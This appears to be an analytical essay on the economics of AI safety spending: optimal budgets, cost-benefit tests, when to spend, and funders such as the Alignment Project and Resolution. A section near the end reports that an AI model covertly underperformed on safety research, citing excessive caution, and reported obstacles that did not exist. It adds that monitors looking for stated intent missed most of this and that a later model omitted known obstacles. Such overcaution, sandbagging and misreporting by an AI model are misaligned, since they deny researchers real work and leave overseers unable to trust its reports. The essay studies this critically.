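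Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove ranged from 0% to 99%. On average, the best budget was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

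Jones chose the ranges because they seemed reasonable, without data on how well safety spending works. The 33.1% depends on those ranges, so it isn't the probability that spending is useless.

These detailed figures come from a March 2025 draft. The simulation results were the same in Jones's January draft and his August slides. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, but does not include the 15.8%, 8.1% or 33.1%. In January 2026, Gilson still reported an average slightly above 8% and a result of zero in about a third of the runs. So the numbers probably did not change, although Jones became more careful in describing them. In January 2025 he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", but by March he wrote that it "could be optimal".

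### When the best budget is zero

The first dollar is the most effective one in Jones's model, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. This happens when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness now means the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 in the baseline. The number of years before the danger arrives is 10. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left by then, so Jones lowers the value of their life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, after discounting. Multiplying 120 by the 1% risk, and by the half of that risk that can be removed, gives a willingness to pay of 0.6 years of GDP.

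The baseline result is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If research were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if only a tenth of the risk were removable, or if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. A sceptic can accept Jones's method and the value he puts on life and still conclude that nobody should spend anything.

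### An inconsistency in the baseline

The baseline result fails a simple check. The recommended programme, which spends 15.8% of GDP for ten years, would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

Jones counts the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. His willingness to pay is 0.6 of one year's GDP, which is the most that removing all of the removable risk could be worth. A programme that takes 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP.

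Charging for all ten years removes "years" from the zero-spending condition. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 (or 0.42 without Jones's rounding), so the best budget is zero. When the corrected condition is applied to the ranges in Jones's simulations, the best budget is zero in more than 80% of cases.

With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The budget of 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk is therefore correct for a 5% risk, the median in Grace's survey. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is justified only if the risk is above about 2.4%.

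The rough estimate needs the same correction, but its conclusion still holds. If 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, spreading it over ten years gives about 0.18% a year. For the United States, that is about $34 billion a year, about 30 times the most that Anthropic could be spending on computing power for safety.

The two versions disagree because they assume the benefits of extra spending shrink at different rates. In the full model, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth. In the rough estimate, a dollar does ten times as much good in a field one-tenth the size. The rough estimate's assumption is more plausible for research, since a small field can start with its best ideas and people. If it is right, spending a few tens of billions is worthwhile even though spending trillions is not.

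In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the more modest claim that it is "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. Whether that is true depends on what the first $100 billion would achieve, which the baseline was not designed to estimate.

### Shulman and Thornley's test of a whole package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley compare a programme's total cost with its total benefit, which avoids the problem of mismatched years. They take the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules and apply it to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

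Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1%, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

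Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of a catastrophe lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points, because a catastrophe might kill only five people in nine.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
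3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes, since $646 billion is well above $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

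These are cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. A stricter test values a year of healthy life at $100,000, as some medical analysts do. It gives a benefit of $412 billion, which only just exceeds the package's cost.

The result is less relevant to AI than it seems, because AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list. About 94% is for biological threats, including $122.4 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in rivers and sewage. The risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is for the whole package, and they don't say how much of it comes from AI research. The pandemic measures could also be worth their cost even if they prevented no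 global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

The AI part can be tested separately. On the same cautious values, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the money would have to prevent roughly one in every 680 AI catastrophes. Many people would consider that a low bar. Shulman and Thornley defend their own figure in much the same way, by asking the reader to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption clearer but isn't evidence for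 it.

Their budget for AI is $1 billion a year, far below the $310 billion that Gilson gives for 1% of American GDP but much more than the government was spending when they wrote. The National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic science, offered a $20 million set of grants for AI safety, which they describe as a promising step.

### What a planner would give up

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask what share of its consumption humanity should be willing to give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk from AI. They compare a future in which advanced AI is certain to be safe with one in which it might not be, and work out how much poorer the safe future could be before a planner acting for everyone would stop preferring it.

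In one of the paper's cases, AI takes over the world's main decisions, and there is a 1% chance that humanity dies out immediately. If humanity survives, there is another 1% chance that it dies out 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 12% of consumption every year to avoid both risks. With a discount rate of 3% and an economy growing by 30% a year, the figure is 25%.

Growiec and Prettner wrongly match this case to the low estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. By their account, LeCun's estimate is so low partly because he thinks a takeover is unlikely. Their calculation starts after the takeover has happened, when the combined risk is about 2%, at least 200 times LeCun's figure.

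The 12% also depends on the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living. The published results imply a level of about $1 a year for someone who now consumes $47,000. If the level for that person were $1,000 a year, the 12% would fall to about 5%.

Another important assumption is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Growiec and Prettner measure with a number, θ. For these payments they set θ at 1, which they consider cautious. With the same 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a planner with a θ of 1 would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for the growth AI could bring. With a θ of 1.5, which they find more realistic, the planner would accept no more than 0.28%. A small change in θ, which economists can't measure precisely, therefore greatly changes how much risk the planner would accept.

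All of these percentages are the price of a perfect remedy, and nobody is selling one.

### From a total to a research budget

A funder therefore needs to know what additional money would achieve. The table below shows how much $1 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe under different assumptions. It also shows the reduction needed for the money to pay for itself, counting only American lives.

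| Assumption | Reduction in risk per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, for the first billion | 1 in 9 million |
| *Needed to break even at $10 million per life, without discounting* | *1 in 3.4 million* |
| *Needed to break even with Shulman and Thornley's cautious values* | *1 in 646,000* |
| Shulman and Thornley's whole package | 1 in 400,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 |

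The three assumptions aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different dangers and periods, but the most optimistic is about 90 times the least optimistic. The break-even points lie between them, so whether safety research is worth its cost depends on which assumption the funder accepts. None of the three comes from measuring what past research achieved.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides from 2025, misdated 2023), put two question marks over the step in Jones's rough estimate that sets the effectiveness of spending at 0.01. In the full model's baseline, at the recommended level of spending, a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.275% of its current level, more than 27 times as much as in the rough estimate.

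One reply is that Jones didn't rely on a single guess, because he varied effectiveness over almost the whole possible range. This reply is weak because his results run from zero to more than a fifth of GDP. A better reply is that a funder only needs to know whether effectiveness is above the break-even point. For a $100 million project, that point is a reduction in risk of 1 in 34 million on the less demanding of the two tests, or 1 in 6.5 million on the stricter one. A funder can be very unsure how much a project would reduce risk and still be confident that the reduction would be larger than that.

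These totals also cover much more than research. Jones models "mitigation", meaning anything that lowers the risk at a cost. His main precedent is the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity. The equivalent for AI would be to develop it more slowly and lose some of the income it would have brought. In his slides, Jones suggests both slowing down and concentrating on narrower systems, such as AI for medical research.

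Gans goes further and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. This is too strong, because it would mean that no safety research helps. But if slowing down accounts for most of the achievable risk reduction, most of Jones's budget would be income lost by slowing AI, and only a small part would be grants. Lashkari points out that Jones treats the speed of AI development and spending on safety as separate choices, while most proposals for managing extreme risks would affect how companies develop AI. Lashkari puts total American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's minimum for safety would be as large as that entire investment.

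It is also unclear who would do the work. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, and they note that the number has certainly grown. If it has grown 25-fold, to 10,000, spending $310 billion a year would mean $31 million per researcher. A $1 billion annual budget that doubled every year would take more than eight years to reach $310 billion, and in Jones's baseline the danger arrives after ten.

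Money can partly relieve this shortage by paying to train new researchers and attracting people who now do capability research. It can also buy computing power, which is becoming a better substitute for staff as AI does more of the research. But experienced people still have to choose the problems and check the answers, and they can supervise only so much work. Extra money might mostly raise salaries at first. Jones's formula leaves out these delays, since it assumes a dollar spent in the first year has the same effect as one spent in the tenth.

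Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year is therefore a more realistic starting point for a government than 1% of GDP. The government could increase that amount as long as new projects seemed likely to exceed the break-even point.

### Doubts about the risk estimates

Every calculation so far starts with a guessed probability. Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust the survey that Jones relies on. People are swayed by a question's wording, handle small probabilities badly, and give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes critics of the survey's origins. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt called such work part of "a well-funded panic campaign", and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, complained that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who expect doom.

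According to Gilson, Jones answers that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want to act, and that 1% is enough. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that the estimates need not be accurate as long as the risks exceed some low value. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the true figure is 2% instead of 5%, but not to someone who thinks it is 0.01%, because at that level a project has to remove a much larger share of the danger to break even.

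In Grace's survey, the middle 90% of estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Since the benefit of research rises in proportion to the risk it reduces, a funder who finds all of these answers equally credible should use the mean of 16.2%, not the much lower median. The drawback is that the budget then depends heavily on the minority who gave very high estimates.

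The same paper also reports how AI models answered the survey question. Their answers averaged 10.2%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models learned from many of the same texts, including the surveys and the arguments about them.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the reasoning behind the probabilities, objecting that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. Gans suggests it might not, because an AI would want to kill us only if we threatened its existence, and we wouldn't threaten something so valuable to us. On this view, the danger would begin only once AI had stopped being economically useful.

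Gans's argument covers only one way that AI could kill people. As Growiec and Prettner point out, a system might compete with us for energy or land even if it did not classify us as a threat. A terrorist could also use an obedient AI to design a virus. Jones includes the terrorist case in his definition of the risk, and Gans thinks malicious use deserves more attention. Anyone whom Gans persuades should lower their estimate of the risk, though not to zero, and perhaps move money from alignment to security and biological defences.

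### Doubts about expected value

A deeper objection is that nobody should multiply probabilities that are little more than guesses. An insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, but experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from 0% to 70%. Treating the average of those estimates as a known frequency hides how little anyone knows.

Lashkari suggests a rule from the economics of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The decision-maker assumes the worst credible probability and picks the action that does best in that case. If credible estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 10%, a government would plan for 10%. At first sight, this rule supports more spending than an expected-value calculation does.

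However, the effectiveness of research is also uncertain. If safety research could credibly achieve nothing, the worst case is a 10% risk that money cannot lower, and the best response is to spend nothing. The rule therefore justifies a large budget if the funder applies it only to the danger, but no budget if the funder also applies it to the research. Using expected value at least avoids this jump, because a 20% chance that research is useless lowers its estimated benefit by only 20%.

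Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual, as Jones has to assume when he uses the value of a statistical life. One of Chevalier's explanations for low asteroid spending is that people mind extinction less than those individual deaths, but Growiec and Prettner give a reason to think the opposite. When one person takes a deadly risk, others survive and have children, but a risk that everyone shares could leave nobody alive. Evolution may therefore have made people more averse to shared risks than to private ones of the same size. If they are right, $10 million per life is too low for valuing extinction risk, and the break-even points in the table are too strict.

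## Deciding whether to spend early or wait

Jones recommends a larger yearly budget when the danger is nearer, but his model doesn't account for the difference between early and late grants. Funders who spend today can pay to train someone who will still be working when advanced AI arrives, while those who wait five years can fund whatever looks most useful by then, unless advanced AI has arrived first.

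### What early money buys

Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk. Training is better done early because researchers can use a skill in every year after they learn it. Recruitment is too, because new people recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent on it could produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. The sooner researchers find out that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort they save.

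Some research has to happen in sequence, so a funder who arrives late can't make up the lost years even with ten times the money. Ord was least sure about this reason for spending early, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. A two-year delay hardly mattered in 2014, when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. It matters much more if advanced AI may be only a few years away.

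Early money is also a hedge. If advanced AI comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra piece of work will make more difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done, and one more unit of work is worth half as much in a field twice the size. He then compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"):

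value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = relative likelihood × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues for estimates. Their median estimate was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. The medians for the other two factors were 1.5 and 10. Multiplying all three gives 3.3, so by these estimates preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI.

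A second model, which assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow, gave the opposite result. Preparing for later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable because that work has longer to grow. The estimates also varied enormously. In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt drew only a weak conclusion, that the field should probably do more to prepare for AI arriving early. He suspected that people avoid such work because they will look silly if AI takes longer.

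### What a funder gains by waiting

Ord's main reason to wait was nearsightedness, his term for the difficulty of seeing the details of a distant problem. Someone who works on AI safety too early may choose the wrong danger or method, do something that others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. For the next decade, he therefore favoured training, recruitment and choosing a direction, with more research on particular risks after that. That decade is over, so his reasoning now supports research much more strongly.

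Society may also be willing to pay more later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society that becomes richer as its technology improves, but also faces more danger. The yearly risk of catastrophe is a constant multiplied by

A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after paying for safety. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people change nothing, the risk doubles. If they give up 29% of what they could now consume, the risk stays where it was, and they still consume 41% more than before. Richer people gain less from another dollar and have more to lose by dying, so they may choose to give up even more. The risk then rises at first and falls later.

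This is a weak reason for a donor to wait five years. An economy growing by 2% a year is only 10% larger by then. If AI makes it grow much faster, the extra money may arrive at the same time as the danger. In the same model, people who expect a more valuable future also have reason to pay for more safety now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly use their model to question whether slowing technology makes people safer. A dangerous stage with a 1% risk each year carries an 18% risk if it lasts 20 years, but 10% if it lasts 10. Shortening the stage reduces this *state risk*, which builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. If each dangerous step is equally dangerous at any speed, though, going faster doesn't reduce *transition risk*, which comes from taking those steps.

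It also requires safety measures to keep pace with the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. A world that automated capability research and left safety research to people would be rather like that example. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, still concludes in its abstract that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. This argument is about technology as a whole, so it isn't a reason for a funder to delay safety grants.

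### A worked example

Suppose a fund has $100 million and can spend it now or in five years. The numbers in this example are invented. Saved money grows by a quarter over the five years, and better knowledge and AI tools make each dollar 1.6 times as useful, so a dollar saved does as much as two dollars spent now. If advanced AI arrives within the five years, the saved money comes too late to help.

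If the chance of that is *p*, a saved dollar is worth 2 × (1 − *p*) on average, while a dollar spent now is worth 1 no matter when AI arrives. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, so the fund should save if *p* is lower and spend if it is higher. If waiting made each dollar ten times as useful, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, the fund should save unless *p* was above 90%.

This calculation leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point about early arrival. Suppose that other funders will have spent $400 million if AI arrives early and $1.4 billion if it arrives late, and that the benefit rises with the logarithm of total spending. If the fund spends *x* million now, its aim is to make this as large as possible:

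p × ln(400 + x) + (1 − p) × ln(1,400 + x + 2(100 − x))

The best *x* is 2,000p − 400, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

| Chance that advanced AI arrives within five years | Spend now | Save for year five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | $0 | $100 million |
| 21% | $20 million | $80 million |
| 22.5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 24% | $80 million | $20 million |
| 25% or more | $100 million | $0 |

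The switch now happens between 20% and 25% instead of at 50%. An extra dollar does about four times as much good in a field that has spent $400 million as in one that has spent $1.6 billion, so the early case counts for more in the decision than its probability alone would suggest.

### Spending a fund over many years

A real fund can revise its decision every year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how much of its capital a fund should spend each year on safety research and on influence over AI developers, while the rest earns a return. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The field was spending at most 3% at the time. The highest rate applied if the safety problem was hard and the median date for AGI's arrival was 2030. With a median of 2050, the rate for the same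 hard problem was about 5% or 6%.

Their chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last units of work achieve little and the middle ones achieve a lot. A small fund may therefore do better to save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve has no slow start, which makes small early grants look better.

Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if funders get a clear warning shortly before advanced AI arrives. With six months' warning and a last-minute burst of spending, the fund's results improved by 36%. In their model, the prospect of a warning slightly raised the best rate of early spending, so it was not a reason to hold back more money for that moment.

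The percentages depend on inputs that Cook and Corlouer guessed and on the assumption that one funder controls all the money. A donor who controls a small part has to predict what others will do, and should spend sooner if the rest are saving. Savings can also be lost. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as a crucial funder in October 2022, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later.

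### Taking computing power from customers or from capability research

Developers face a similar choice about when to use their chips for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one developer during the 18 months between the automation of coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its computing power doubles every six months.

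Gan holds the following fixed:

- Total computing power grows at the same rate however the developer divides it.
- Each level of capability is equally dangerous on every path, apart from the protection that safety knowledge provides.
- The danger ends when the developer reaches the final level.
- The developer obeys a regulator and has no aims of its own.

The regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, but limits how much service customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

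If the extra safety work uses customers' computing power, new capabilities arrive on time but customers get less service until then. If it uses computing power from capability research, customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when capability research ends. The delay gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each dangerous level of capability, so a unit of computing power taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

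Whether that is worth the delay depends on how many of the freed chips can serve customers at once. If all of them can, taking computing power from capability research hurts customers 68% more than taking it from them directly. If none of them can, taking it from capability research hurts customers less. The answer changes when customers' final share of computing power is 63.5%.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing power, because each cut to it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan takes this as a reason to slow capability research. But the 73% includes serving free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

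The timing of safety work makes a large difference in the model:

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for safety until 30% of the way to the final capability level, then 5%, taken from customers | 52.1% |
| Safety share falling over twelve stages, taken from customers | 51.0% |
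| Best rule tested, which also takes some from capability research | 50.1% |

The twelve-stage rule puts more than a third of all computing power into safety at the start and reduces that share to 5% by the halfway point. It does well because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger, and three quarters of the danger comes in the second half. Customers also lose less when the cut comes early, because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models.

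Taking computing power from capability research as well lowers the risk by only 0.9 percentage points more, because at this budget customers still lose fairly little by giving up service. When Gan allows them to lose six times as much, being able to draw on capability research matters far more. It cuts the risk from 30% to 14.5% if customers can't use the freed chips.

If the starting risk is 25% instead of the AI Futures Project's 75%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to about 14%. Gan also assumes that safety research works well enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the model's results aren't evidence that such research works.

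Gan also makes an assumption that matters more for timing, which is that by the end of the period AI makes capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power but gives safety research no such boost. The case for putting safety first could fail if safety research became more than about 3.2 times as productive over that period. Anyone who expects AI to speed up both kinds of research equally therefore has a reason to doubt Gan's result.

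### How fast AI is improving

The chance that advanced AI arrives within five years depends on the pace of progress, and two reports from November 2026 suggest that pace is fast. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration might last.

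METR's other report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR also charts how long a person would need to do the test tasks that models can complete. If that time doubled every four months, for example, it would grow from one day to 64 days in two years.

These tasks are tidier than most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

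Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence next year, but a weaker one for putting the five-year chance below 20%, since task lengths would still grow 32-fold in five years if they doubled only once a year. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to determine the date and that the field should plan for a wide range of dates. For a large funder, that probably means spending a good part of the money now and keeping a reserve.

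### Relying on AI to do the safety research

Progress in AI makes waiting dangerous, but it also gives funders a reason to wait. If AI can soon do a month of safety research in a day, a funder who waits could buy far more of it for the same money. But the funder would have to trust the results, and a finding from OpenAI shows how such results can go wrong.

When OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, for safety research, they noticed that it was abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家.

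OpenAI then tested Astra on pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation made one task look like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

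The six-point gap shrank to 5 points when OpenAI removed open refusals, and to 4.7 points when it also removed the cases in which Astra's written reasoning showed an intention to hide that it was holding back. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor that looks for a stated plan to do less would therefore miss most of the problem.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. Its simplest explanation for the model's underperformance on safety research tasks is excessive caution, because much of that research looks harmful, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. This is a problem because a safety researcher might well add such an instruction. Nate Soares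 of MIRI took the finding as a sign that developers don't understand their models and should back off. Even if excessive caution is the cause, researchers could conclude that a promising method had failed when the model had barely tried it.

A loss of this size would change the worked example. If the 1.6-fold gain in usefulness came entirely from AI doing the research, and AI did only ten sixteenths as much on safety tasks, the gain would disappear, leaving only the investment return. The fund should then spend everything now if the chance of early arrival was above about 8%, instead of 25%. One coding test can't show how much real research would suffer, and OpenAI may fix this fault. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't settle the worry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that it was more capable of AI research but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

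A funder who hopes to rely on AI for safety research later can therefore pay now for two ways to check its work. Paired tests like OpenAI's can show whether each new model works as hard on safety as on other research, and experienced researchers can repeat a sample of what it does. Those researchers take years to train, so a funder who waits for AI to do the research may have nobody to check it.

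## Choosing who should pay and by what means

A funder who decides to pay now has several options, each addressing a different reason why companies spend too little. A grant pays for research that nobody could sell. A liability law makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, but doesn't fund outside researchers. A tax on AI chips can both make developers pay for more of that harm and fund research, provided the government spends the revenue on research.

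| Means of payment | What it corrects | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | Spillovers, and neglect of people not yet born | A few donors decide, and their money can disappear |
| Government grants | Spillovers within a country | Decisions are slow, and a new government can cut the budget |
| Government institutes | Lack of independent testing | Specialists leave, and developers control access to their models |
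| Tax on AI chips | Harm to outsiders that developers don't pay for | Computing moves abroad, or legislators spend the revenue on other things |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders | The damage exceeds what the company can pay, or nobody can prove the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | Spillovers between developers | Insurers can't price the risk and avoid speculative research |
| Funds shared with developers | Spillovers between developers | Developers gain influence over what researchers study |

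### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The government invited other governments, donors and companies to contribute money or computing power, or to invest in start-ups working on alignment. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several foundations, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes also support it.

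The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants, or about one applicant in 13. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000.

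Most of the projects the institute describes would do badly on the capture test. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Any developer could use the results of either project without paying. A Stanford project on making the outcome of training more predictable is less clear, because it might also make training faster, which developers would pay for.

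OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money, which raises the question of whether it can steer the research. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects win. This promise is fairly credible because the institute oversees the selection. A developer could still refuse to fund a later round if it disliked earlier results, but the fund could survive losing a fifth of its budget.

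The fund has been less reliable than its backers hoped. In February 2026 the institute said applications for a second round would open that summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Resolution's $160 million

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) gave $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research. That is more than four times what the Alignment Project's 60 projects shared, which was about $36 million at the exchange rate that made OpenAI's £5.6 million worth $7.5 million.

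The grant was also much faster. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation, compared with about seven months from the Alignment Project's launch to its first awards. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grants explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him.

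Resolution gets a base of $108 million. A further $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. This protects the donor from giving a new organisation more than it can use, a real risk when Resolution hopes to have between 40 and 80 staff within two years. Neither condition depends on what the research finds. That makes sense for exploratory work, because a group that had to show success before its next payment would avoid risky projects, and Resolution admits that all of its projects could fail.

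Resolution wants theoretical reasons to expect a system that behaves well in tests to behave well elsewhere. Its founders considered working inside a developer but decided against it. They think that if they find only evidence that alignment is hard, it will be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also believe developers' safety teams have settled on too few approaches.

Their independence has limits. Resolution needs access to the most capable models, which it expects developers to grant only if security is strong. It also plans to raise more money from a mix of sources, at a time when it expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing to reach the field.

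The British government lost staff to Resolution, whose founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and two members of the team that ran the Alignment Project. Irving gave family reasons for leaving, so a bigger government budget might not have kept him. The departures may also have been unrelated to the missing second round. But a donor who pays for a new organisation should, when judging what it adds, subtract the work its staff would have done in their old jobs. Resolution says that the field is short of experienced researchers and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage.

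### What governments do well and badly

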